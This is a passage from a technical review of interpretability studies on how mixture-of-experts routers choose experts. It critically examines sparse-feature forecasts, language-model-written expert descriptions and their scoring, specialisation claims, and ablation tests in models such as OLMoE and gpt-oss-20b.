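One of its comparisons shows that information can predict a router's logits well without contributing to them. With the history summarised in 32 numbers in each case, the lists of selected experts explained 67% of the variance in OLMoE's layer-12 logits, while the experts' combined outputs explained 20%. Judged by prediction alone, the lists would be the better explanation, but only the outputs can affect the router. Compression probably accounts for much of the difference in variance explained, because a few numbers can preserve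 a short list far better than a long vector.

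## Evidence from prediction: forecasting the chosen expert from sparse features

A list of the experts chosen earlier can help forecast a router's choice, but it doesn't describe the token. Sparse features could explain the choice better, since each one ideally represents a concept. Lasy and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoder features forecast the chosen experts in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b.

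### How the forecasts work and how to score them

Each expert had its own classifier, which computed a weighted sum of the feature activations at a token and converted it into a probability that the expert was among the router's top *k*. The training labels were the router's actual choices, and the whole test used about a million tokens.

Each classifier gets an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

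Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of a layer's experts with equal weight, so a rarely used expert counts as much as a popular one. Both models run one expert in eight, so a classifier that always answered "selected" would have a precision of 12.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.22, which is a more useful baseline than zero. If precision and recall were both 0.73, the classifiers would find about three of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b runs on each token.

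The simplest baseline uses only the current token. It counts how often each vocabulary entry went to each expert in the training text and predicts the most frequent experts. A second version counts pairs of the previous and current token. Two more baselines use the residual stream. One, which Lasy and colleagues call the neuron probe, keeps the stream's coordinates with the highest activations, sets the others to zero and trains a linear classifier on the result. The other does the same after rotating the stream onto its principal components, the directions along which it varies most. Both keep as many values per token as the autoencoder has active features, 32 for OLMoE and 128 for gpt-oss-20b.

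| Input to the forecast | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Previous and current token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Stream coordinates | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The features score highest in both models, but by different margins. In gpt-oss-20b, they score more than twice as high as token pairs. In OLMoE, the current token alone scores three-quarters as high as the features, and principal components come within 0.06 of the features' score.

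The comparison is unequal even though both classifiers use 128 active values. The gpt-oss-20b autoencoder selects its 128 features from 131,072, while the baseline selects its coordinates from 2,880, so the feature classifier has about 45 times as many weights to fit. The autoencoder was also trained to preserve as much of the vector as possible with 128 values. The model wasn't trained to concentrate the stream's information in 128 coordinates, so discarding the other 2,752 probably loses a lot of it.

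Lasy and colleagues' result supports the claim that a short list of features predicts routing better than an equally short list of coordinates. Their broader conclusion, that the gain is specific to the learned features rather than to any linear readout of the stream, goes too far because they don't report a classifier that uses all 2,880 coordinates. The features are computed from the stream, so they can't contain information that it lacks, although the encoder's nonlinear step may make some of that information easier for a linear classifier to use. A short list of predictive features is still useful for explanation, because 2,880 coordinates are too many for a person to interpret.

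### The failure at layer 16

Layer 12 is one of the more favourable of the five gpt-oss-20b layers in the study. The last row of this table gives the dictionary error as the fraction of variance unexplained.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| Previous and current token | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
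| 128 principal components | 0.544 | 0.623 | 0.536 | 0.494 | 0.366 |
| 128 stream coordinates | 0.519 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.559 | 0.630 |
| 128 SAE features | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |
| Dictionary error | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.137 | 0.191 | 0.117 |

The features outperform the coordinates by 0.06 on average over the five layers, compared with 0.14 at layer 12. They barely outperform token pairs at layer 4, and at layer 16 they fall below both the coordinates and the principal components.

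The coordinate baseline scores 0.559 at layer 16, close to its average over the five layers. So the stream there contains usable information about the choice of expert, and the autoencoder apparently loses it. Lasy and colleagues point to the dictionary error, which is highest at this layer. A second autoencoder with only 64 active features has an even higher error there, 0.232, and its classifiers score 0.297.

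Some of the improvement from 0.297 to 0.439 could come from giving the classifiers twice as many active inputs. But when they received only 64 of the better autoencoder's 128 active features, the score was still 0.400. Most of the gain therefore remains with the same number of inputs, which supports the paper's claim that a better dictionary helps.

Their broader claim that reconstruction quality correlates with prediction across layers depends almost entirely on layer 16. Among the other four layers, better reconstruction mostly goes with worse prediction. Layer 4 has by far the smallest reconstruction error of the four but the lowest prediction score. At layer 8, the autoencoder with 64 features reconstructs the stream less well than the one with 128, but its classifiers score slightly higher, at 0.725 against 0.702.

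The average error is also too similar at layers 12 and 16 to explain such different scores. More likely, the missing part at layer 16 lies along directions that matter for the router's margins. Lasy and colleagues report only the average error over all directions, so we can't tell from their results whether this is true.

### How many features a forecast needs

A single feature would be the clearest reason for a router's choice of expert. To test how well one feature explains the choice, Lasy and colleagues set all but a limited number of each token's active features to zero in gpt-oss-20b.

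| Features kept per token | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.183 | 0.260 | 0.185 | 0.089 | 0.280 |
| 8 | 0.235 | 0.380 | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.617 |
| 16 | 0.349 | 0.408 | 0.434 | 0.387 | 0.694 |
| 32 | 0.490 | 0.640 | 0.632 | 0.414 | 0.749 |
| 64 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.400 | 0.777 |
| 128 | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

With one feature, F1 at three of the five layers is below 0.22, the score for always answering "selected". Part of the reason is that a classifier with weak evidence for an event with a 12.5% base rate will usually answer "no", which greatly lowers F1. But even 16 features do worse than token pairs at layers 4, 8 and 16.

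Layer 20 is different, since eight features reach 78% of its full score. Wang and colleagues found that unrelated texts can activate nearly the same experts in late gpt-oss-20b layers, but this repetition can't be the main reason for layer 20's high scores. It would make experts easier to forecast for the current-token baseline too, and that baseline scores only 0.369 at layer 20.

Lasy and colleagues take the rising scores as evidence that routing depends on several distinct concepts at once. The experiment suggests that a single feature is unlikely to explain routing in general, but it is weaker evidence against single-feature explanations of individual choices. The classifiers for all 32 experts have to use the same retained feature, and four of those experts run on each token. A feature that determines whether one expert is chosen may not help predict the other three.

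The experiment also doesn't rank the features by their contribution to each expert's margin. It probably keeps the most active features, so it could set to zero a decisive feature with a modest activation. A proper test of whether a single feature can explain a choice would keep the largest contributor to a given expert's margin and check how often that contribution alone exceeds the margin. Needing many features also doesn't mean that there are as many separate reasons, because several features can carry overlapping information. Lasy and colleagues describe the routing information as redundantly encoded.

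They also compared the classifiers' probabilities with the router's. The average rank correlation across the 32 experts was above 0.7 at layers 8, 12 and 20, so at these layers the features recover much of the full ranking even though the classifiers were trained only on yes-or-no labels. It was 0.41 at layer 16 and only 0.26 at layer 4. The mean squared error was about 0.03 at every layer, which is not reassuring, though they read it as close agreement. A forecast of zero for every expert would have an error of at most 1/32, or 0.031, because the router's 32 probabilities add up to one and so their squares add up to at most one.

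### Choosing the features that support an expert

A classifier with 131,072 weights still isn't an explanation, so someone has to pick the features that matter for each expert. Lasy and colleagues start from *c*_if, their gradient estimate of how much a feature adds to an expert's margin. They set negative values to zero and compare the average at tokens that went to the expert with the average at tokens that didn't:

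*S*_if = mean of *c*⁺_if when expert *i* runs − mean of *c*⁺_if when it doesn't

The subtraction removes any background offset, so a feature that adds an average of 0.5 to expert A's margin at A's tokens and 0.1 at other tokens gets a value of 0.4.

The formula also sets negative values to zero, which discards features that keep an expert from running, so an expert that handles everything except code could never be described as "not code". Averaging over all tokens favours common features. A feature that adds 5 to the margin but is active at one in a thousand of the expert's tokens contributes 0.005 to the first average, while one that adds 0.1 at half of them contributes 0.05. The rare feature ranks lower even though it may well decide the choice wherever it occurs.

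Each feature can also belong to only one expert's list, usually that of the expert for which it scores highest. This makes the lists easier to tell apart but incomplete as causal explanations, because when a router must choose four experts, the same feature will often support several of them.

They compared this score with two simpler ones. The first is the difference in raw activation:

*ρ*_if = mean of *z*_f when expert *i* runs − mean of *z*_f when it doesn't

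The first criterion for selecting features uses the router's record of choices but not its weights. The second is the cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and the router weight vector, which uses the weights but no text. For each criterion, a new linear classifier was trained on only the top *n* features per expert.

The margin score gave the best forecasts at all five layers of gpt-oss-20b and for every *n*. The activation difference was nearly as good. Cosine similarity was clearly worse for short lists, but all three converged for long ones. Beyond about 50 features per expert, the average score improved only gradually.

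The activation difference does nearly as well even though it can't distinguish a feature that the router uses from one that merely occurs alongside it. This happens because a freshly trained classifier can use any feature that correlates with the choice. The test can therefore show that a list of features is informative, but it isn't designed to show that those features cause the choice. The scores also don't come from identical data, since each classifier trains only on tokens where at least one of its selected features is active, and those tokens differ between lists.

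This may not be a fair test of cosine similarity. The formula compares a feature's decoder direction with the raw router row, without applying the normalisation gain or subtracting the average row or the competing expert's row. It also doesn't account for how strongly or how often the feature is active.

### The autoencoder reads the stream before attention

All these features come from the residual stream before a layer's attention block, while the router reads the stream after attention and normalisation. The *fall update* from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, credits the gpt-oss-20b autoencoders to Andy Arditi. The site lists one that reads the stream after layer 15. The same vector enters layer 16's attention block, so this is probably the autoencoder used in the test that gave the poor result at layer 16.

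Forecasts made from the earlier position may be almost as accurate. Engineers who run large models on small machines have studied a harder version of the problem, because they want to load the right experts from slow memory before the router selects them. Kong, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPrefetch*, trained a narrow linear map from one layer's router input to the next layer's logits. That input lacks both the first layer's expert output and the next layer's attention output. When the map guessed as many experts as the router selects, it still recovered 85–89% of the selected experts in a vision-language version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. FATE, a method that needs no training, recovered 81–85%.

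*Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) attributes the success of such look-ahead to the residual stream changing little between consecutive layers. *Budgeting Bytes* (2026) tested the same position as the autoencoders, the stream before attention. In a small model with four experts per layer, a probe there could hide 83% of the time spent waiting for experts, against 59% for a probe on the token embedding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper describes routing as "almost entirely determined by the pre-attention hidden state", but the probe was a two-layer network, so the result doesn't show that a weighted sum would be enough.

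Average accuracy can hide layers where prediction fails. *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) reports that a one-layer look-ahead in a running system, using the next router's own weights, recovered 64.7% of selections on average, with a range of 1% to 84% across layers. Layer 4 of gpt-oss-20b may be a milder case of the same problem. Its dictionary loses less than 4% of the variance, but features, coordinates and principal components all score below 0.6. Attention may add much of the information that router uses, although a full readout of the stream might also do better than these sparse ones.

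Decomposing a choice is harder than forecasting it, because a forecast can rely on correlations. If tokens with a certain feature usually receive certain information from an attention head, a classifier can use the feature to predict the expert correctly, even though the router responded to the information from the head, which the feature list leaves out.

The gradient in the margin estimate may or may not correct for this. Lasy and colleagues use *x* for the router's input when they define the router and for the residual stream before attention when they describe the classifiers, so the gradient with respect to *x* could be calculated in two ways. The first takes the gradient at the router's input and applies it to feature directions from before attention. This measures only the direct contribution, and unless it also includes the normaliser, tokens whose residual stream has a large norm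 get too much weight in the averages. The second carries the gradient back through normalisation and attention, which adds an estimate of how the feature changes what attention writes at the same position.

The two calculations can disagree even in sign. Suppose a feature adds 0.3 directly to A's margin over C but also causes an attention head in the same block to add something that lowers the margin by 0.4. The first calculation gives +0.3 and the second about −0.1. It is unclear from the paper which calculation produced the lists, and anyone using *c*_if to explain a single choice would need to know.

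### Why a retrained classifier is not the router

A linear classifier given the router's complete input generally wouldn't reach a macro-F1 of 1, even though the router is itself linear, because each expert's classifier has a fixed threshold, while the logit that the expert's own logit must exceed varies between tokens. Three inputs to the router in the worked example, with *k* = 1, show the difference.

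| Input | A | B | C | Does A run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 5) | 2 | 3 | −1 | No |
| (1, 2, −3) | 2 | −1 | 3 | No |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The third input lies halfway between the first two, so any weighted sum of the coordinates gives it the average of their scores. A linear classifier that correctly rejects the first two must therefore also reject the third. A's logit does not distinguish the inputs, because it is 2 in all three cases. Training all the experts' scores together and then applying the top-*k* rule would remove this limit, because copying the router's rows would predict every choice correctly.

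The score of 0.730 at layer 12 thus combines up to three kinds of loss, which a series of classifiers could separate. A linear classifier per expert on the router's complete input would measure the loss from the fixed threshold. Using the complete stream before attention as input instead would add the loss from the early position, and using features in place of the stream would add the loss from the dictionary. Lasy and colleagues report results only for the classifiers that use features, so one can't tell whether 0.730 is close to the best possible score for this kind of classifier or far below it.

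The new classifier could score highly even if the reconstruction is poor. If the autoencoder drops the direction that the router reads but keeps a feature that usually accompanies it, the classifier can rely on that feature instead. A test without retraining would avoid this problem by replacing the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, running the model's own attention block, normalisation and router, and counting how many of the original experts still run. A low count would mean that the dictionary lacks something the router uses, however well a new classifier does.

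Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, use the router's choice to improve a dictionary of features instead of using features to predict the choice. Their method, NR-SAE, gives each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features and uses only the dictionaries of the eight selected experts. These dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs. Dictionaries with the same total number of features, indexed by an expert's rank instead of its identity, explained 48.1%, and dictionaries assigned to experts at random for each text explained 38.7%. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, because each expert can write to at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions, and knowing the expert reveals which ones. The result suggests that knowing an expert's identity helps describe its output. The method takes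 the router's choice as given, so it doesn't explain that choice, and Bistras and Johnson haven't tested whether people can interpret the features.

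## Evidence from scored explanations: how often the reasons can be put into words

A list of predictive features explains an expert's routing only once someone describes in words what the features respond to. Lasy and colleagues used one language model to write these descriptions and a second model to predict from them when each expert runs. They scored the predictions to measure how well words can explain each expert's routing.

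### From 45 features to a paragraph

RouterInterp, the method the paper is named after, starts from the 45 features with the highest margin scores for an expert. For each feature, it collects passages centred on a token where the feature is active. The router selected the expert at that token in some passages but not in others, which are called "hard negatives". Claude Sonnet 5 reads the passages, grouped by feature, and writes one description of when the expert runs.

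The hard negatives help the model find the relevant context. Suppose a feature is active at every opening bracket, but the expert runs only at brackets that follow a function name in Python code. Comparing the two sets of passages shows that the expert runs only when the function name is present. The instructions also tell the model to merge features that show the same pattern, to avoid vague descriptions such as "technical text", and not to write "activates on X but not Y". Like the selection of features, this last rule leaves out anything that keeps an expert from running.

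Descriptions get longer roughly in proportion to the number of features. Going from 25 to 45 features adds about 90 tokens but only about 0.03 to the score, which is why Lasy and colleagues stopped at 45.

Their published example is expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which they picked at random. According to its description, the expert runs on:

- injuries and medical conditions, especially "bruise" and its variants, and fragments of words such as "blister" and "infarct"
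- technical and structured writing, including code, mathematics, scientific notation, legal citations and their punctuation
- the last pieces of brand names, company names and technical terms, as in "Leica Microsystems GmbH"
- electronic components such as diodes, resistors and rectifiers

The parts about injuries and electronics are specific, but words for bruises and diodes are far too rare to account for much of the one token in eight that an average expert receives. Most of the expert's tokens must either fit the broad part about technical writing or fall outside the description. The broad part also resembles the catch-alls that the instructions forbid, because it fits a large share of the tokens in any collection of code, research papers and court rulings, including many that the router sends elsewhere.

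### How well the descriptions predict routing

The second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gets a description and 100 passages. The expert ran on at least one token in 15 of the passages, and those tokens are highlighted. It never ran in the other 85, which have similar numbers of random tokens highlighted. The model rates each passage from 0 to 4 on how well at least one highlighted token fits the description in context. A rating of 2 or more counts as a prediction that the expert ran.

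The table gives the average F1 scores. Answering "yes" to every passage would score 0.26.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| List of frequent token pairs | 0.313 | – |
| Written summary of frequent tokens | 0.352 | – |
| Written summary of frequent token pairs | 0.417 | – |
| Description from passages with the highest router scores | 0.417 | – |
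| Description from passages where the expert had the largest effect | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.492 | 0.602 |

RouterInterp scored highest at every layer of both models. Lasy and colleagues report a gain of about 65% over token lists on gpt-oss-20b, but token lists barely beat always answering "yes". RouterInterp beats the descriptions from high-scoring passages, a stronger baseline, by about 18%.

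Precision and recall show where the gain comes from. These figures are for gpt-oss-20b, with the autoencoder that has 64 active features per token.

| Basis of the description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent token pairs | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Passages with the highest router scores | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| RouterInterp | 0.47 | 0.64 |

In a typical RouterInterp test, the scorer would recognise about 10 of the 15 passages where the expert ran and wrongly accept about 11 of the 85 where it didn't. With descriptions from high-scoring passages, it would recognise about 12 of the 15 but wrongly accept about 28 of the 85. So RouterInterp's descriptions are not just longer lists that match more text.

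Lasy and colleagues credit the sparse features for this. But the features also sort the evidence into 45 varied groups, and that grouping alone might keep the writer from focusing on the expert's most common use. Sorting the same number of passages with an ordinary clustering method would distinguish between the two explanations.

The test is easier than it looks in one respect, because passages where an expert never runs are unusual. If routing choices were independent, an average expert would receive none of the tokens in a 32-token passage only 1.4% of the time. Real choices cluster, so such passages are more common than that, but they still tend to come from text far from the expert's usual material. The hard negatives would make a stricter test, since the scorer would have to distinguish one bracket from another rather than a bracket from a recipe. Lasy and colleagues used hard negatives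 to write the descriptions but not to score them.

Features can also get high description scores while forecasting the routing poorly. With 128 active features, layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b had the best forecasts of the five layers but the worst written descriptions, at 0.448. Layer 16 had the worst forecasts and the second-best descriptions, at 0.516. With 64 active features, the two rankings are nearly unrelated. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the writing and scoring steps can mask the quality of the autoencoder. Alternatively, late layers may route on properties that are easy to compute from features but hard to name.

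### How people judged the same passages

To check the scorer, Lasy and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human raters on 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Two people judged each passage. They agreed with each other on 81% of the passages, and the scorer agreed with people on 86%.

Raters can agree by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

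*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.49 between people and 0.60 between people and the model. Both values are uncertain by about 0.15, so the difference doesn't show that the model is the more consistent judge. The two values imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on more than 60% of the passages.

The model therefore seems an acceptable substitute for a human reader. The check doesn't establish that the descriptions are correct, because it compares the raters with each other rather than with the router. People also disagreed about roughly one passage in five, so readers often can't tell whether a description applies.

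### Why a score of 0.8 may be no better than 0.5

Herbst and colleagues report much higher scores. They had Gemini 3 Flash Preview write a label of 3 to 12 words for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. When Lasy and colleagues applied their own test to the same method, it scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE.

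Much of the gap comes from the share of positive passages. Herbst and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative passages per expert, so answering "yes" every time scores 0.67. The same strategy scores 0.26 when 15% of the passages are positive.

The balance of positives and negatives also affects the F1 of informative labels. Suppose a label leads the scorer to accept 80% of the passages where the expert ran and 20% of those where it didn't. With ten passages of each kind, its F1 is 0.80. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the scorer correctly accepts 12 passages and wrongly accepts 17, so precision falls to 0.41 and F1 to 0.55. Converting in the other direction, RouterInterp's average precision and recall would give an F1 of about 0.72 on a balanced set. The conversion depends on the type of error, though, and a label that never causes false alarms has the same F1 at any balance.

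The choice of passages also widens the gap. The labels from Herbst and colleagues passed a test whose positive passages came from the 40, out of about 62,500, where an expert had its largest effect. Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions on a wider range of the expert's work. The scoring rules also differed, since GPT-5.6 Luna was told to reject matches based only on a shared word or topic.

Some labels failed even on the favourable passages, and most of the five that Herbst and colleagues analyse were too narrow. The label for one OLMoE expert in the last layer mentioned verbs of achievement and overcoming. The expert also ran before ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", so the label had perfect precision but a recall of 0.1. In a larger test by Lasy and colleagues, 19% of OLMoE experts also got labels that were too narrow, and these labels scored exactly zero.

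### Do experts have one job or many?

The two groups also disagree about what experts specialise in. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and not in broad subjects such as biology. Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics, which they call superposed specialisation. They argue that, as in ordinary superposition, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference.

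Their main test counts the subjects among each expert's top 20 features. A language model describes each feature, another model turns the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into about 50 groups. An expert for a single subject should have all 20 features in one group. Twenty features scattered at random over 50 equally large groups would occupy

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 groups

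The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, so one expert's features are more alike than randomly chosen features, but far from uniform.

The result rules out one cluster per expert, which is a very strict version of the single-subject hypothesis. With 50 groups, a medical expert might well have features for anatomy, diseases and surgery in three different groups. The figure of 16.6 is also too high if the groups differ in size, because large groups collect more of the features. Shuffling the real features among experts would give a better baseline. The rule that each feature can belong to only one expert may also add to the apparent variety, since experts that share a subject have to divide its features.

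Other evidence also suggests that broad subjects explain the router's choices poorly. Lasy and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on 10 million tokens from 16 kinds of text, including code, scientific papers and legal documents. They divided each kind's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole collection. A few experts had a high ratio for one kind, but most of the ratios were close to 1.

What experts write to the residual stream supports the narrow-task view more clearly than what the router sends them. OLMoE's expert 59 in layer 14 promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "spell", but the tokens it receives are mainly common words such as "and", "of" and "into". Herbst and colleagues compared each of these two mixes of tokens with the layer's average, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). With the vocabulary divided into 5,000 groups, the expert scored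 0.417 for the tokens it promotes and 0.102 for the tokens it receives.

The low input score doesn't rule out a selective router. The measure counts words without their context, so the router might send this expert "and" only when it occurs in text about games. But an average expert receives an eighth of ordinary text, and far less than an eighth is about games. Unless this expert runs unusually rarely, it must also process a lot of text that its label doesn't mention.

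Herbst and colleagues also use single neurons as evidence. Across 58 concepts, such as verbs or text inside a fraction, the best neuron in a mixture-of-experts model usually detected the concept better than the best neuron in a comparable dense model. The mixture-of-experts models have an advantage in this comparison, because OLMoE has about eight times as many neurons to choose from as the dense OLMo-1B. Even if every neuron stood for one concept, an expert could contain neurons for many unrelated concepts, so this wouldn't show that the router selects the expert for a single reason.

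Both accounts can be true of the same expert. One expert in layer 11 of OLMoE runs on the "i" of "i.e.", on "j" before "ungle", on "An" before "swers" and on the drive letter in a file path. These cases are unrelated in topic, so clustering by topic would probably scatter them, but in each one the expert helps to complete a string from its first characters. The label that Herbst and colleagues obtained for this expert mentioned only abbreviations and scored 0.46. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts generally group tokens that have similar content or tokens that need similar processing.

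A shared function would make an expert easier to describe, but wouldn't necessarily explain how the router recognises the tokens. The router needs a direction in the residual stream that is present at "i", "j" and "An", and the description "completes strings" doesn't identify that direction.

### The argument from hidden-state geometry

Wang and colleagues argue that specialisation comes from the arrangement of the hidden states rather than from the router. Their central result limits how far apart the logits of two tokens can be. In the notation used above, with router matrix *R* and inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂:

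‖*R x*₁ − *R x*₂‖ ≤ ‖*R* Π‖ · ‖Π(*x*₁ − *x*₂)‖ + ‖*R*(*I* − Π)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)‖

Π projects a vector onto the strongest directions in the data, and ‖*R* Π‖ is the most that the router can stretch a vector along them. The proof separates the difference between the two inputs into a part along those directions and a remainder, then uses ‖*R* Π‖ to limit how much the first part can change the logits. When the remainder is small, tokens with similar inputs must have similar logits.

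The bound is correct but of little use when experts' logits are close. If two experts have logits of 2.00 and 1.99 at one token and 1.99 and 2.00 at another, the tokens go to different experts when *k* is 1, even though the logits are almost identical. The paper's own data show that small differences can matter. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but a different expert took sixth place at more than 40% of tokens. Some of those experts may only have swapped ranks with a neighbour, so the set of selected experts probably changed less often.

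Wang and colleagues call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but in their measurements dissimilar hidden states sometimes gave similar logits. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the differences between logits were also far below the bound.

They support their pessimism about human readability with comparisons between whole texts. In one, they ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model.

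An overlap of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets, because two random sets that each contain 70% of the experts would overlap by 54% on this measure. The comparison with different problems is more informative, and it suggests that a solution's wording and style affect routing at least as much as its mathematical subject.

In another comparison, Ling-mini used nearly the same experts for both prompts in each pair. Once it began to answer, the experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which pairs would diverge. In gpt-oss-20b, removing 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts, but substantially once the text included answers.

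These results are good evidence against inferring an expert's role from the subject of a text, but weaker evidence against written explanations in general. Experts that specialise in narrow tasks or in mixed collections of features could produce the same patterns, since two solutions to one problem can differ in notation, phrasing and layout at nearly every token. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a detailed description could predict which tokens an expert receives, and RouterInterp's scores show that it can to some extent.

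### What the scores say about a single decision

None of these papers reports how often a written explanation gives the right reason for a single routing decision. The published F1 scores are for descriptions of experts and can't be converted into such a rate.

RouterInterp's test counts a passage as a success if the description fits at least one highlighted token. If each passage has four highlighted tokens and the description fits each one independently, it needs to fit only 23% of tokens to reach the published recall of 64% of passages. If the four tokens always fit or fail together, it needs to fit 64% of them. That recall is compatible with any rate between these two, and it measures only whether the description fits the tokens, not whether it explains why the router chose the expert.

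A description that lists many alternatives can also fit a token without identifying why the router chose the expert. For example, if the router sends the token "diode" in a patent to expert 2, the description fits both because the word names an electronic component and because a patent is technical writing. The scorer would answer "yes" whether the electronics feature supplied nearly all of the expert's margin or the router chose the expert for the technical style and sent it the next ten tokens as well.

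The test also doesn't measure whether a description explains why one expert ran instead of another. The scorer sees one description at a time, and the descriptions of ten experts might all fit the same token even though the router can select only four. A more direct test would be to give a reader the token and all 32 descriptions and have them pick the four experts that ran. On average, one in eight random picks would be correct.

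Herbst and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing single decisions. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they had a model write 20 test sentences like the one about the elephant in the room, using only the expert's label. In most cases, the expert ran and was among the top eight contributors to the word it was meant to promote, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs is in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80% of the time, which is unremarkable because an average expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens.

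The matched sentences are evidence that the labels identify conditions under which the experts run. But they measure how often an expert runs when the text fits its label. To explain a choice the router has already made, we need to know how often the label fits when the expert runs. Model-written sentences are also likely to be typical cases. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative summaries and testing them by removing experts and trying unfamiliar text.

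RouterInterp already provides most of what is needed to score explanations of single decisions. Each part of a description comes from known features, and the algebra gives each feature's contribution to the margin at every token. One could add up the contributions for each part, find the part with the largest total, and check how often a reader who sees only the text and the description picks that part. The dictionary error would also have to be a possible answer, since at some tokens it may contribute more than any part of the description.

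## Evidence from intervention: removing the supposed cause and watching the choice

A feature or an earlier expert can contribute a lot to a router's margin even if the choice doesn't depend on it, because other parts of the model may compensate when it is removed. The result of a removal test therefore depends on how much of the model the experiment allows to respond.

### Deleting a contribution or removing its source

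Deleting a contribution means subtracting one component's term from a single router's logits and ranking the experts again, without rerunning the model. Removing the source means setting the component's output to zero where it enters the residual stream and rerunning every later layer, which measures the component's total effect.

The three-expert worked example shows how far these two tests can differ. A's margin over C is 0.4, and the earlier expert contributes 0.5 to it, so deleting that contribution puts C ahead by 0.1. But the attention head runs later, and its output may depend on what the expert wrote. Suppose that without the expert, the head writes (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) instead of (0.1, 0.5, 0.3). The head then contributes 0 to the margin instead of −0.4, and A stays ahead by 0.3. The stream vector is also shorter, so the recomputed normaliser scales it up by a factor of 1.73, and the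 margin becomes 0.52. Removing the expert therefore raises A's margin by 0.12, even though the expert's direct contribution was positive.

The head in this example compensates for the loss, but a later layer can also amplify it. If the head had written (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) instead, C would have won by a wider margin than the direct contribution predicts. Li and colleagues describe a real case of compensation in the name-completion task they ran on OLMoE. Backup name-mover heads have little effect while the regular name movers work, but become active when the regular ones are removed. Deleting the regular heads' contributions would not reveal this, because the backup heads' outputs would stay the same.

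In a mixture-of-experts model, removing a component at layer 3 can also change which experts run at layer 4, and those experts may write something quite different to the residual stream. A small change can therefore grow large before it reaches the router under study.

Both tests are legitimate. Deleting a component's contribution from the vector the router received shows whether the router's choice depended on that contribution, while removing the component itself shows whether the model would have made the same choice without it.

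### The removal tests on M1E9

M1E9 in OLMoE stood out for the high variance of its contributions to later routers. Li and colleagues checked whether high variance goes with real changes in ranking. For each expert in layer 1, they set its contributions to the logits at layers 5, 10 and 15 to zero, and measured how far the experts originally in the top eight moved:

average rank change = (1/*K*) Σ |original rank − new rank|, over the *K* selected experts

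M1E9 caused by far the largest changes at all three layers, while the other experts in layer 1 had only weak effects. The plot's scale runs to 7 places, so M1E9's largest value is probably above 4. Eight experts that only swap places among themselves can move by at most 4 places on average, so a value above 4 means that some of them dropped out of the top eight.

Across the experts of layer 1, the rank correlation between variance and rank change was 0.595 at layer 5, 0.708 at layer 10 and 0.580 at layer 15. Li and colleagues present this as a causal analysis, but it only deletes contributions, and the variance comes from those same contributions. The correlations therefore show that variance summarises the contributions fairly well, but not what would happen if M1E9 did not run.

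Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to that. They set an expert's output to zero and recomputed the map of influence between layers, which normally has stripes at expert layers 1 and 4. Zeroing M1E9 removed both stripes. Zeroing M4E14, the expert behind the layer-4 stripe, left only a faint layer-1 stripe. Zeroing M1E18, another layer-1 expert with fairly high variance, left both stripes in place. They conclude that M1E9 activates M4E14, and that the two must occur together to influence later routers strongly.

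M1E9 plausibly activates M4E14, but the vanished stripe doesn't establish this, because M4E14 might still have run and written something smaller. Counting how often M4E14 ran after removing M1E9 would show whether it did.

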